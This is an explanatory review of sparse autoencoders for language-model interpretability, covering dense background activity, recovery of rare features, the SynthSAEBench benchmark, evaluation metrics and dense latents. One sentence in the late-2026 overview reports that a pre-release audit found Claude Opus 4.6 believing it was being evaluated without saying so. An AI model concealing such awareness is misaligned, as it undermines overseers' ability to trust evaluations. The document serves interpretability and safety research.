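# Finding rare and co-occurring features with sparse autoencoders when background activity is dense

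## What a sparse autoencoder is and why background activity matters

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one. It represents the activity on each input as a short list of active entries from a large dictionary, which it learns from the data without labels. The idea comes from sparse coding, an older technique in neuroscience and signal processing. Two groups applied it to language models in 2023, and this early work found entries that fired on DNA sequences or legal terminology. Entries that rarely fire have proved much harder to learn. One suspected reason is that some activity inside a network is present on almost every input, and an autoencoder limited to a few entries at a time can use several of them to represent it.

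### Activations, features and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each one through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model holds a list of numbers for each token, called the activation. The activation is also a point in a space with one dimension per number. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google that appears repeatedly in this literature, that space has 2,304 dimensions.

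The properties that a model represents about its input (the text is in French, the sentence mentions a dog) are its features. Dictionary learning assumes that each feature corresponds to one direction in activation space, and that an activation is a sparse sum of such directions plus an error:

$$x = \sum_j a_j v_j + \varepsilon$$

Here $v_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, $a_j \ge 0$ is its strength on this input, and nearly all the $a_j$ are zero. The error $\varepsilon$ contains whatever does not fit, possibly including parts of how models represent days, months and years. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes evidence that models lay these out on circles in two-dimensional planes, which no single direction captures, though that interpretation is disputed.

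A single neuron, meaning one number in such a list, often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the storing of more features than there are dimensions. A space of $n$ dimensions fits at most $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, so with more features than that, some directions must overlap. A reading along one of these directions then includes part of any feature that overlaps with it.

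Sparsity keeps this interference tolerable. In Shi and colleagues' smallest example, one number stores two on-off features, the first as +1 and the second as −1. A positive value means the first is on, and a negative value means the second is on. If each feature fires independently with probability $p$, the value is misread only when both are on, which has probability $p^2$. At $p = 0.01$, that is one input in ten thousand.

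Cancellation is a much bigger problem when one of the two features is nearly always active. The two cancel whenever both fire, so if the first fires on 90% of inputs and the second on one in ten thousand, the second is missed on 90% of the inputs where it fires.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

An autoencoder estimates the directions and strengths from activations alone. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, set out the baseline form that most later versions modify:

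$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{enc}(x - b_{dec}) + b_{enc}\big)$$

$$\hat{x} = b_{dec} + W_{dec} f(x) = b_{dec} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

The encoder subtracts an offset $b_{dec}$ from the activation and compares the result with $M$ learned patterns, the rows of $W_{enc}$. The ReLU function then sets negative results to zero, which gives the code $f(x)$, one non-negative number for each of $M$ latents. The decoder multiplies each latent's number by that latent's direction $d_i$, a column of $W_{dec}$, and adds the products to the offset. $M$ is much larger than $n$. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used 32 latents per dimension, or 73,728 for Gemma-2-2B. Many papers also call latents "features", but a latent is only an estimate and may not match any feature of the model.

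Training adjusts the weights to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_1$$

averaged over many activations. The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the code's entries multiplied by a constant $\lambda$. Designers hold every $d_i$ at length one, since otherwise training could halve the code, double the directions and collect a smaller penalty for the same reconstruction.

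Designers want to keep L0, the average number of latents active on one input, small. L0 has no useful gradient, so they penalise L1 instead, but this also pulls active latents below their correct values, an effect called shrinkage. For a single latent whose correct value is $a$, minimising $(a - f)^2 + \lambda f$ gives $f = a - \lambda/2$, so with $a = 1$ and $\lambda = 1$ the autoencoder returns one half. A feature weaker than $\lambda/2$ disappears from the code.

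Several later designs limit activity in other ways. The gated autoencoder of Rajamanoharan and colleagues splits the encoder into a yes-or-no gate and an estimate of magnitude, and penalises only the gate. It needed about half as many active latents for comparable fidelity. TopK keeps the $k$ largest encoder outputs on each input and sets the rest to zero, so the designer chooses the count directly. BatchTopK makes the same selection across a batch, which fixes the average count but lets it vary between inputs. JumpReLU learns a threshold $\theta_i$ for each latent, leaving values above it unchanged and setting those below it to zero. Its loss directly penalises the number of active latents, using an approximate gradient for the thresholds. A gated encoder whose two paths share their directions is equivalent to a JumpReLU encoder.

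All of these can produce dead latents, which never fire on the evaluation data and so waste dictionary space. Shi and colleagues cite a figure of up to 90% dead latents in very wide dictionaries trained without countermeasures. A TopK autoencoder with 16 million latents, trained on GPT-4 activations, kept the share to 7% by using better initial encoder weights and an extra loss that trains dead latents on the leftover reconstruction error.

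### A worked example in two dimensions

Three unit directions fit into a plane at 120 degrees to one another:

$$d_1 = (1,\ 0), \quad d_2 = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \quad d_3 = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

Each pair of directions has an inner product of −0.5. The encoder uses these same directions as its patterns, with all offsets at zero. If only feature 1 is on, with strength 2, the activation is $(2, 0)$ and the encoder's raw outputs are 2, −1 and −1. ReLU sets the negative outputs to zero, so the code is $(2, 0, 0)$ and the reconstruction is exact. Shi and colleagues use this arrangement to show that three features can share two dimensions without loss if only one fires at a time.

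If feature 2 is also active, with strength 1, the activation becomes $2d_1 + d_2 = (1.5,\ 0.87)$. The raw outputs are 1.5, 0 and −1.5, which gives the code $(1.5, 0, 0)$ and the reconstruction $(1.5, 0)$. The code misses feature 2 and underestimates feature 1, and the squared error is 0.75. In general, the second latent's raw output is $a_2 - a_1/2$, so the code misses feature 2 unless it is more than half as strong as feature 1. Allowing more active latents doesn't help, because TopK with $k = 2$ would select the second latent with a value of zero.

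An encoder whose patterns differ from the decoder's can do better on this input. The patterns $(1,\ 0.58)$ and $(0,\ 1.15)$ for the first two latents return exactly 2 and 1. However, they raise the squared error from 0.75 to 1 when feature 1 fires with feature 3 at those strengths. Training averages the loss over inputs, so it will tend to favour the more common pair. If all three features fire equally, the activation is $(0, 0)$, the same as for an input with no active features, so no encoder can tell the two apart.

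### The dense background and the rare features

In a real network, background activity plays the role of feature 1. It consists of directions that are active on nearly every token, whatever the text is about. The offset $b_{dec}$ absorbs only the constant part of this activity. Latents have to represent the part that varies in strength from token to token, so those latents fire on a large share of all tokens.

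Dense background activity causes crowding as well as the interference just worked through. L0 equals the sum of the firing probabilities of all the latents, so at an L0 of 160, one of the settings that Korznikov and colleagues tested, the average latent among 73,728 fires on about one token in 460. Forty latents that each fired on half of all tokens would account for 20 of the 160. A latent that fires once in a million tokens adds almost nothing to L0, but on the one token where it matters, TopK keeps it only if its output is among the $k$ largest.

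Background can also take up dictionary space. Shi and colleagues describe an ordinary autoencoder that had 593 latents clustered around a single high-variance direction, while one also trained to preserve the model's final output had two. Overwriting that direction with values from other inputs, after the first token, barely changed the model's output, so most of the 593 latents described something that had little effect on it. Squared error rewards an autoencoder for reproducing both high-variance and constantly present activity, though the two are not quite the same.

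Rare features are hard to recover even without a dense background. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with firing probabilities from about three in a million to about 6%. They gave four types of autoencoder the correct number of latents and the correct L0. All four explained about 71% of the variance in the data, but BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka (a design with nested dictionaries) recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, and TopK recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among those that fire most often. No feature in this data was close to always on, so a dense background would add to the difficulty.

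One response is to give the background a route of its own. The designs that follow this idea are versions of one general form:

$$\hat{x} = b + \underbrace{U V x}_{\text{dense path}} + \underbrace{\sum_i f_i\, d_i}_{\text{sparse dictionary}} + \underbrace{h(f)}_{\text{optional higher level}}$$

In the dense path, $V$ compresses the activation to a small number $r$ of values and $U$ expands them, with no limit on how often those values may be active. The sparse dictionary works as before, either on the activation or on what remains after subtracting the dense path's output. The higher level $h$ takes the sparse code as its input. It may group latents, or add a term for two features that have a joint effect neither has alone. Two independent features that each fire on one token in a thousand fire together on only one in a million.

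The two-dimensional example shows how a dense path can reduce error on some inputs and increase it on others. Suppose the path has a single channel that reads and writes along $d_1$. For the activation $2d_1 + d_2$, it reproduces $(1.5, 0)$ and leaves $(0,\ 0.87)$ for the dictionary. The second latent now fires, and the squared error drops from 0.75 to 0.19. The latent fires at 0.75 instead of 1 because feature 2 overlaps with $d_1$, so the dense path removes part of it. When feature 2 is on alone, adding the dense path raises the squared error from zero to 0.19. The tradeoff is worthwhile if the background is almost always present.

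### Why rare features matter for safety

Much of what a safety team wants to detect is probably uncommon in ordinary text. *Decoding Dark Matter* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2024) lists detecting deception as one use for rare features, along with finding outliers in healthcare and under-represented groups in fairness work. It points out that a loss averaged over inputs favours frequent concepts, while rare ones may be signs of a safety violation. This is a reason to look among rare features, but one would have to measure how often a deception feature fires in a given model.

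Capturing rare concepts by enlarging the dictionary may take far more latents than existing autoencoders have. Muhamed and colleagues report an observation from Anthropic's large 2024 autoencoders that a concept appearing once in a billion tokens may require a dictionary of a billion latents. Those autoencoders had latents for some San Francisco neighbourhoods but none for smaller things such as coffee shops or street intersections. The largest, trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, had 34 million latents, of which roughly 12 million were alive. The training data can also be too small. Korznikov and colleagues trained on 500 million tokens, and a once-in-a-billion concept is more likely than not to be absent from a sample of that size.

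### Where sparse autoencoders stand in late 2026

The two best-known industrial interpretability teams have both moved away from the programme that made sparse autoencoders popular. In December 2025, Smith and seven colleagues described Google DeepMind's pivot from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving particular problems directly, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Lindsey (2026) reported a similar shift at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, dated 3 December. The Anthropic team's main aim had been to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components, but it now favours work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey's reasons include that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output may catch fewer problems, and that investigators of recent incidents need to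 know what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Both reasons make rare internal signals more important, whichever tool finds them.

Some newer tools don't use a sparse dictionary. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains one language model to describe an activation in words and a second to rebuild the activation from the description. During the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method turned up cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated and did not say so. *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) presents an improved "Jacobian lens", which reads out a model's intermediate concepts with one linear map per layer.

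A more basic objection concerns superposition itself. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the classic examples of superposition and can study neurons directly. In preliminary audits of the model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron) appeared to have one main function. If that holds up, the case for learning a separate dictionary is much weaker. But Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and notes that the figure depends on how far one looks into a neuron's weak activations. That caveat matters here because the second feature in the worked example was lost when it was a faint signal under a strong one.

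Researchers still build and release sparse autoencoders. Following open collections for the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a suite for three Qwen3 models in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*. They also used selected latents to steer a model towards refusing requests.

It is hard to tell from the usual scores how much such a dictionary has learned. Korznikov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on real activations while holding some of the autoencoders' parameters at or near random values. These scored close to fully trained ones on automated interpretability ratings (0.87 against 0.90), on probing for known concepts with a few latents (0.69 against 0.72) and on targeted edits of model behaviour (0.73 against 0.72). One restricted version kept every decoder direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to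 its random start. This still lets a direction turn by up to 37 degrees, so the dictionary was not purely random. But its scores were close to those of an unrestricted one, and there is no list of the true features in real activations to check either dictionary against.

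## Building a test in which the true features are known

Researchers have no list of the true features in a real model, but they can choose a set of directions, generate artificial activations from them and train an autoencoder on the result. They can then count how many of the directions the autoencoder recovers. Many groups have run tests like this, but often with fewer than ten independent features, and each with its own data, so their results are hard to compare. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides a standard version with 16,384 features. Training one autoencoder on it takes 15 to 20 minutes on a single high-end GPU.

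### How the generator makes an activation

The generator draws 16,384 random directions in a space of 768 dimensions, one for each feature, then adjusts them for 100 steps to reduce their overlap. Some overlap has to remain because there are more directions than dimensions. On average, a feature has an absolute cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its nearest neighbour. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would overlap about as much in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B.

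Each feature $i$ also gets a firing probability $p_i$. Like word frequencies, these probabilities follow a Zipf-like curve, with a few common features and a long tail of rare ones. They fall as $i^{-0.5}$, from 0.4 for the most common feature to 0.0005 for the rarest.

To decide which features fire on a given input, the generator draws one number $g_i$ per feature from a bell curve and compares it with a threshold:

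$$z_i = 1 \ \text{ if } \ g_i > \Phi^{-1}(1 - p_i), \quad \text{otherwise } z_i = 0$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The threshold is 0.25 for the most common feature and 3.29 for the rarest. Each $g_i$ is a mixture of 25 random numbers that all features share and one of its own. This makes the $g_i$ correlated, so some pairs of features fire together more often than chance and others less often. With the benchmark's settings, a typical pair of features has a correlation of about 0.05, positive or negative.

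A correlation this weak has a much larger relative effect on rare features than on common ones. Two features that each fire on 40% of inputs will fire together about 5% more often than if they were independent. Two of the rarest features will fire together about 80% more often, but that is still only one input in 2.2 million, up from one in 4 million. In the recommended training run of 200 million inputs, such a pair fires together about 90 times.

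Next, the generator gives each firing feature a strength:

$$a_i = z_i \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(\mu_i + \sigma_i \varepsilon_i)$$

where $\varepsilon_i$ is random noise. The average strength $\mu_i$ declines from 5 for the most common feature to 4 for the rarest, and the spread $\sigma_i$ differs between features.

The generator then applies a hierarchy to 10,880 of the features, which form 128 trees with four children per parent and three levels below the root. A child can fire only if its parent does, just as "golden retriever" implies "dog". Siblings are mutually exclusive, so if several pass their thresholds, the generator keeps one at random. A child's strength also rises and falls with its parent's. These rules would make children fire too rarely, so the generator raises their initial probabilities. If a child is meant to fire on 2% of inputs and its parent fires on 10%, the generator starts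 with a probability of 20%, then raises it further to make up for the times a sibling is kept instead.

Finally, it adds everything up:

$$x = b + \sum_i a_i v_i$$

The autoencoder sees only $x$. The recommended dictionary has 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, on the grounds that autoencoders for real models are almost certainly too narrow as well. According to the benchmark's documentation, Decode Research's *SynthSAEBench*, about 34 features are active on an average input, and about 25 of these are among the 4,096 most common. The other 12,288 features account for the remaining nine, so on average each fires on about one input in 1,400.

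### Scoring a dictionary against the true features

The mean correlation coefficient, or MCC, pairs latents with true features one to one, choosing the pairs that give the highest total similarity. It is the average cosine similarity of those pairs, ignoring sign:

$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(M, N)} \sum_{(i,j)\ \text{paired}} \lvert d_j \cdot v_i \rvert$$

for $M$ latents and $N$ features. Uniqueness drops the one-to-one rule. Each latent $j$ goes with its closest feature $i^*(j)$, even if another latent has the same one, and the score is the number of different features chosen, divided by $M$.

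The remaining scores treat each latent as a detector for its closest feature:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{inputs where both fire}}{\text{inputs where the latent fires}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{inputs where both fire}}{\text{inputs where the feature fires}}$$

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The benchmark averages F1 over latents.

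Suppose a test has four perpendicular features, three latents and 1,000 inputs. Feature A fires on 200 of the inputs and feature C on 10.

| | A | B | C | D | Latent fires | Together with closest feature | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 200 | 190 (A) | 0.95 |
| Latent 2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 80 (A) | 0.53 |
| Latent 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 16 | 8 (C) | 0.62 |

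The columns for A to D give cosine similarities. The best one-to-one pairing is latent 1 with A, 2 with B and 3 with C, so the MCC is (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.8) / 3 = 0.77. Latents 1 and 2 are both closest to A, so uniqueness is 2/3. The average F1 is 0.70.

Latent 3 shows why the benchmark uses F1 instead of accuracy. It makes 10 mistakes in 1,000 inputs (eight false alarms and two misses), so it is 99% accurate, the same as a latent that never fires would be.

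Feature D has no latent of its own, but this doesn't lower the dictionary's scores. MCC divides by the number of features or the number of latents, whichever is smaller, and F1 averages over latents, so neither score counts the features that the dictionary leaves out. On the standard benchmark, at least 12,288 features have no matching latent.

### Why rare features need a separate score

Even among features that have partners, an average can hide poor recovery of the rare ones. A dictionary that matched the most common 90% of its features perfectly, and the rest only at the chance similarity of about 0.15, would have an MCC of 0.915, well above any of the published results below.

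A test for rare features should therefore sort the true features into bands by firing probability and report each band separately. The useful figures for each band are the share of features whose cosine similarity to a latent is above a cut-off such as 0.8, and the recall on inputs where the band's features fire. Both figures should include every true feature in the band, even those with no matching latent.

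The test set has to be large enough to measure recall on the rarest features. Decode Research's example code evaluates on 500,000 inputs, where the rarest feature fires about 250 times, enough to measure its recall to within a few percentage points. But two given features that rare will probably never fire together in the same sample. To test combinations, a builder has to generate inputs where both features of a chosen pair fire and compare them with inputs where only one does.

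### How five designs compare

Decode Research publishes these averages for an L0 of 25, which is roughly the number of the 4,096 most common features active on each input:

| Design | F1 | MCC | Uniqueness | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | 0.879 | 0.793 | 0.999 | 0.779 |
| BatchTopK | 0.732 | 0.757 | 0.984 | 0.792 |
| JumpReLU | 0.732 | 0.753 | 0.989 | 0.795 |
| Standard (L1) | 0.556 | 0.604 | 0.898 | 0.765 |
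| Matching Pursuit | 0.446 | 0.693 | 0.828 | 0.835 |

Matryoshka, which also trains the first part of its dictionary to reconstruct each activation without the rest, recovers features best but explains less variance than every design except the L1 autoencoder. Matching Pursuit, which picks latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before picking the next, has the highest explained variance but the lowest F1 in the table, so choosing a design by reconstruction would select the worst detector.

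Matryoshka's lead depends partly on L0. At an L0 of 20, BatchTopK has a slightly higher MCC than Matryoshka (0.753 against 0.746), which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute to dead latents in Matryoshka at low L0. Raising L0 improves recall in all the designs and lowers precision. None of the designs comes close to a supervised classifier. Logistic regression, trained on the activations with the true labels, reached an average F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the activations contain information that the autoencoders fail to extract.

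To find out why Matching Pursuit reconstructs so well, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 while keeping the same number of features. With fewer dimensions, the feature directions overlap more. As overlap increased, the other designs explained less variance, while Matching Pursuit explained more but its MCC and F1 fell. They think its flexible encoder exploits accidental overlaps between directions by combining latents that fit the activation but don't correspond to the features that produced it.

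They also varied the strength of the correlations between features. Stronger correlations raised explained variance for most designs and slightly lowered F1. This fits earlier findings that autoencoders use a single latent for features that often fire together. A design meant to find combinations of features could therefore improve its reconstruction score by getting worse at separating those features.

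These scores have already improved a lot. In March 2026, one of the benchmark's authors had Claude Opus 4.6 run experiments in a loop to improve them, with occasional suggestions. *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs* reports a resulting F1 of 0.97, which matches the supervised classifier, and an MCC of 0.84. The MCC may have little room left to rise, because a dictionary of 4,096 latents reached only about 0.87 even with perfect knowledge of which features were active. This is probably because each latent also absorbs part of the features that have no latent of their own.

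One of Claude's changes was an encoder that refines its first estimate over a few steps. Running it for more than three steps raised explained variance but made the latents follow the true features less well, much as Matching Pursuit does. The author suspects that some of the gains are specific to this synthetic model. Early trials on language models gave mixed results, and the refining encoder seemed to break at the setting that had worked on synthetic data. Anyone tuning a design on the benchmark should set aside some differently configured versions of the benchmark for a final check.

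### A wider dictionary and random baselines

In the synthetic test by Korznikov and colleagues described earlier, three of the four designs missed more than 90% of the features despite having a latent for each. Rarity is only part of the reason. In a second version of the test, every feature fired with the same probability, 0.00625. TopK then recovered 99.9% of the features, compared with 43% when the probabilities varied, so for that design at least, uneven frequency caused many of the misses. But BatchTopK found only 3 of 3,200 features at a cosine similarity above 0.8, even with equal probabilities. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's fixed number of active latents for each input leaves less room for alternative solutions.

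They also ran their four designs on SynthSAEBench, and the ranking conflicts with the one above. TopK came first and Matryoshka last, scoring 0.64 and 0.31 at an L0 of 20. However, they kept the training settings from their own test and used a different measure, the similarity of each true feature to its closest latent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's comparison doesn't include plain TopK. A run with matched settings and both measures would be needed to settle which design is better, and its results should be broken down by frequency to show how each design handles rare features.

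Korznikov and colleagues trained three versions of partly random autoencoders on real activations. One had fixed random decoder directions, one had fixed random encoder patterns, and the third, described earlier, kept each decoder direction close to its random start. Most of the small gaps between these and fully trained autoencoders are statistically significant. Over 30 comparisons, full training significantly improved explained variance every time, probing with one latent 21 times, and targeted edits 20 times. The gap in probing grows when the classifier can use five latents, to 0.85 against 0.80 for one design.

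The version that stayed close to its random start did best of the three on most measures. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given feature direction lying within reach of any of its latents is below one in $10^{315}$. But a latent can be useful without matching a feature exactly. A direction that starts perpendicular to a feature and can turn 37 degrees can reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it, which is about the average match of the L1 autoencoder on SynthSAEBench. So this baseline is good evidence that the usual scores don't distinguish rough matches from close ones, but much weaker evidence that trained dictionaries are no better than random.

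### What synthetic data leaves out

Failing a synthetic test is more informative than passing it. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso present their benchmark as a lower bound, since a design that can't find linear features in data made of nothing else is unlikely to work on a real model. Every feature in the benchmark is a single direction, so a high score doesn't show that an autoencoder would represent the days of the week well if a model arranges them on a circle. Nobody knows how many features a real model has or how strongly they correlate, so the benchmark's settings are guesses. Real networks may also have structure that nobody has thought to simulate.

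The standard configuration has no dense background either. Its offset $b$ is the same on every input, so a decoder offset can absorb it. Only about fifteen features fire on more than a tenth of inputs, and none on more than 40%. To test a dense path, a builder has to add several directions that are active on nearly every input with varying strength, which is easy because the toolkit accepts custom probabilities and strengths. But a narrow linear path can represent a background built from a few linear directions, so the test would favour designs that have such a path.

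### Scores on real networks

For these reasons, a builder also needs scores from real models. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, brought together eight and applied them to more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs. One measures how well a language model still predicts text when the reconstruction replaces its activation. Another asks a language model to describe a latent and then to predict where it fires. Sparse probing tries to detect a labelled concept, such as the language of a text, from a few latents. A fourth score looks for absorption. The other four change latents and observe the effect:

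- RAVEL tests whether swapping latents can change one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing others.
- The unlearning score tests whether suppressing latents removes knowledge of biology while leaving other knowledge intact.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier that has confused two attributes, such as profession and gender, and tests whether removing the latents for one of them corrects it.
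- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) removes the latents for one class and tests whether the classifier for that class suffers more than the others.

On Gemma-2-2B, Matryoshka did best on five of the eight scores (absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP) at L0 values between 40 and 200, again with worse reconstruction than some rivals. This supports the synthetic ranking less strongly than it appears to, because two of those five scores have since failed an audit by Chanin (2026), a co-author of both benchmarks. The audit, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, repeated the measurements with different random seeds, tracked them through training and compared them with the true answers on synthetic data.

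TPP scores got worse during training for every autoencoder tested when 50 or more latents were removed. At the usual setting of ten latents, TPP's correlation with MCC on synthetic data was −0.03, and repeated runs on the same autoencoder gave scores with a standard deviation of 39% of the mean. SCR did better at ten latents, with a correlation of 0.65, but it ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of the 35 trained ones. At 500 latents its correlation was −0.64, so better dictionaries tended to score lower. Chanin recommends dropping both metrics. Without them, Matryoshka's lead on real models depends on the other three scores, and the audit did not cover absorption.

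The most reliable score was a version of sparse probing that used 113 datasets instead of five, and it changed by only 0.2% between reruns. But when Chanin shuffled the decoder directions among the latents, which destroys the dictionary, neither the probing scores nor the automated descriptions changed noticeably. Both depend on when latents fire, not on which directions the latents write. Small design changes are also hard to detect. Of 34 measures, only seven could reliably distinguish four variants of a Matryoshka autoencoder, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. Evaluating one change properly on a language model can easily cost over $1,000 in computing, according to an estimate in the write-up of the Claude experiment.

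None of this tests rare features directly. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that scores based on labels cover only a small part of what a model represents, and the concepts that have labels, such as professions and languages, tend to be common. Even on synthetic data, Chanin could not build SCR tasks from features outside the 4,096 most common, because no pair fired together the required 100 times in samples of 60,000 inputs.

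### Matching latents to human labels

If people have labelled the data in detail, a test can treat each label as a true feature and compute F1 on real activations. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) did this for two vision models in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, using photographs labelled with details such as the pattern on a bird's breast. For each label, they looked for the single latent, or combination of up to three, that matched it best. Unlike several existing scores, theirs fell clearly when they replaced the trained autoencoder with an untrained one.

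Larger dictionaries get higher scores even without training, since they offer more latents. Klotz and colleagues corrected for this by subtracting the score of an untrained autoencoder of the same size. They also edited images to change one attribute at a time and checked whether the matched latents responded. For TopK autoencoders on the bird photographs, the corrected score kept rising up to 2,048 latents, while the response to edits peaked at a much smaller size and then dropped sharply. Some of the improvement in score therefore probably came from latents that responded to something else in the picture that was correlated with the attribute.

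The F1 score a latent can get by chance also depends on how common the concept is. A latent that is always on has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the concept's frequency $\pi$, so its F1 is $2\pi/(1+\pi)$. That is 0.67 for a concept in half the images and 0.02 for a concept in 1% of them. For very rare concepts, a latent can score well with one chance hit. Suppose a concept appears in 3 of 1,000 images and every latent fires on 3 images at random. A latent that hits one of the three has an F1 of 0.33. About one of 128 latents will do so by chance, as will about 37 of 4,096. Using such scores for rare concepts therefore requires an untrained baseline for each frequency band, and enough labelled examples in the rarest band that one chance hit has little effect on the score.

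## Separating the dense background from the sparse features

The standard synthetic benchmark has no dense background, but real networks seem to have one. An autoencoder trained on a language model usually learns some dense latents, defined here as latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens. They could be a flaw of training, in which case a better loss should remove them. Or the model itself may have signals that are active on most tokens, which the autoencoder has to represent.

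### What dense latents represent

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested these explanations by removing the suspected signal and training again. They found the subspace spanned by the dense latents of an autoencoder for the last layer of Gemma-2-2B (layer 25), then zeroed the part of every activation in that subspace. A new autoencoder trained on the altered activations learned far fewer dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace of an equal number of non-dense latents, as a control, the dense latents appeared again. Dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents gave the same result. The number of dense latents levelled off within about 100,000 steps, so longer training made no difference.

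So the dense latents arise from the activations. The experiment doesn't show that every dense latent matches a signal the model uses, and Sun and colleagues suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse features.

Most dense latents come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. A latent's value can't go below zero, so an autoencoder needs two latents to represent a signal that swings both ways along a line. To measure this, Sun and colleagues gave each latent $i$ a score based on its encoder pattern $e_i$ and its decoder direction $d_i$:

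$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i}\ \cos(e_i, e_j)\,\cos(d_i, d_j)$$

When two latents are opposite in both respects, each cosine is near −1, so the product is near 1. Most latents that fire on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. Near-duplicates would also score high, but the autoencoders contained none. The pattern held for JumpReLU and TopK autoencoders, and for both GPT-2 and Gemma.

A pair like this uses two dictionary entries and fills one of the active slots in the sparse code on nearly every token. A linear channel could carry the same signal with one number, because its value can be negative.

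Sun and colleagues sorted dense latents into six classes, using an automatic test for each:

| Class | What it follows | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text | Rank correlation above 0.4, positive or negative |
| Context-binding | The main topic at this point in the text | Over 75% of the changes caused by steering go the expected way |
| Nullspace | For some latents, how uncertain the next-token prediction is | Over 20% of the encoder pattern lies in the ten directions with the least direct effect on the output |
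| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 most affected tokens share a first letter |
| Meaningful-word | Whether the token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb | The word class predicts firing with an AUC above 0.75 |
| PCA | The direction of greatest variance | Cosine similarity above 0.75 |

Latents for sentence position and word class are mostly in the early layers, context-binding latents are in the middle layers, and alphabet latents become dense only in the last layer. In that layer, 21 alphabet latents make up 20% of the dense latents, so there are about a hundred dense latents in total. Each fires on at least a tenth of tokens, so together they take up at least ten places in the code on an average token.

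Some of this background affects the model's output indirectly. Before predicting a token, Gemma rescales each activation to a standard size. If the activation has a large component in a direction with little direct effect on the output, rescaling shrinks its other components and makes the prediction less certain. When Sun and colleagues removed the direction of one nullspace pair, the predictions became more certain, and the effect was much smaller when they held the rescaling factor fixed.

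Context-binding latents are the hardest to reconcile with the usual view that each direction has one meaning. One pair seemed to separate facts about casinos from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues steered the model along such pairs and had a second language model judge which side's passages the generated text resembled. For the pairs that steered best, the judge rated 2 to 5% of cases unclear when the passages came from the same text, but 53 to 80% when they came from other texts. Such a direction may hold whatever topic is current, or it may represent something general that nobody has managed to describe.

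The six classes together cover less than half of the dense latents. The workshop paper *Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents* describes dense latents as aligned with the principal directions of variance, but Sun and colleagues found this to be only partly true. One pair reconstructs most of the first principal component, while the other dense latents have little of their length in the top five components. The most frequent signals are therefore not always the largest, which matters for training a dense path.

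### Reconstruction error that a linear map can predict

Autoencoders' reconstruction errors also contain background activity. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) fitted a linear map to predict the error $x - \hat{x}$ from the activation $x$, using 150,000 activations, and tested it on 97,000 others. Across autoencoders for two Gemma models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, the map predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error. The share was lower for autoencoders with wider dictionaries or more active latents. Shrinkage, which makes reconstructions too short, explains little of this predictability. If the map were only correcting for shrinkage, its output would point in the same direction as $x$, but the cosine similarity between the two was about 0.5.

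Engels and colleagues propose that an autoencoder's reconstruction error has three parts: dense content, features the dictionary has not yet learned, and mistakes the autoencoder introduces. A linear map can predict much of the first two but little of the third. To test this, they trained one new autoencoder on the predictable part of the error and another on the unpredictable part. The first left 54% of the variance unexplained, against 59% for the second, and its latents scored about five points higher on automated interpretability. This suggests that the predictable part contains more unlearned sparse features.

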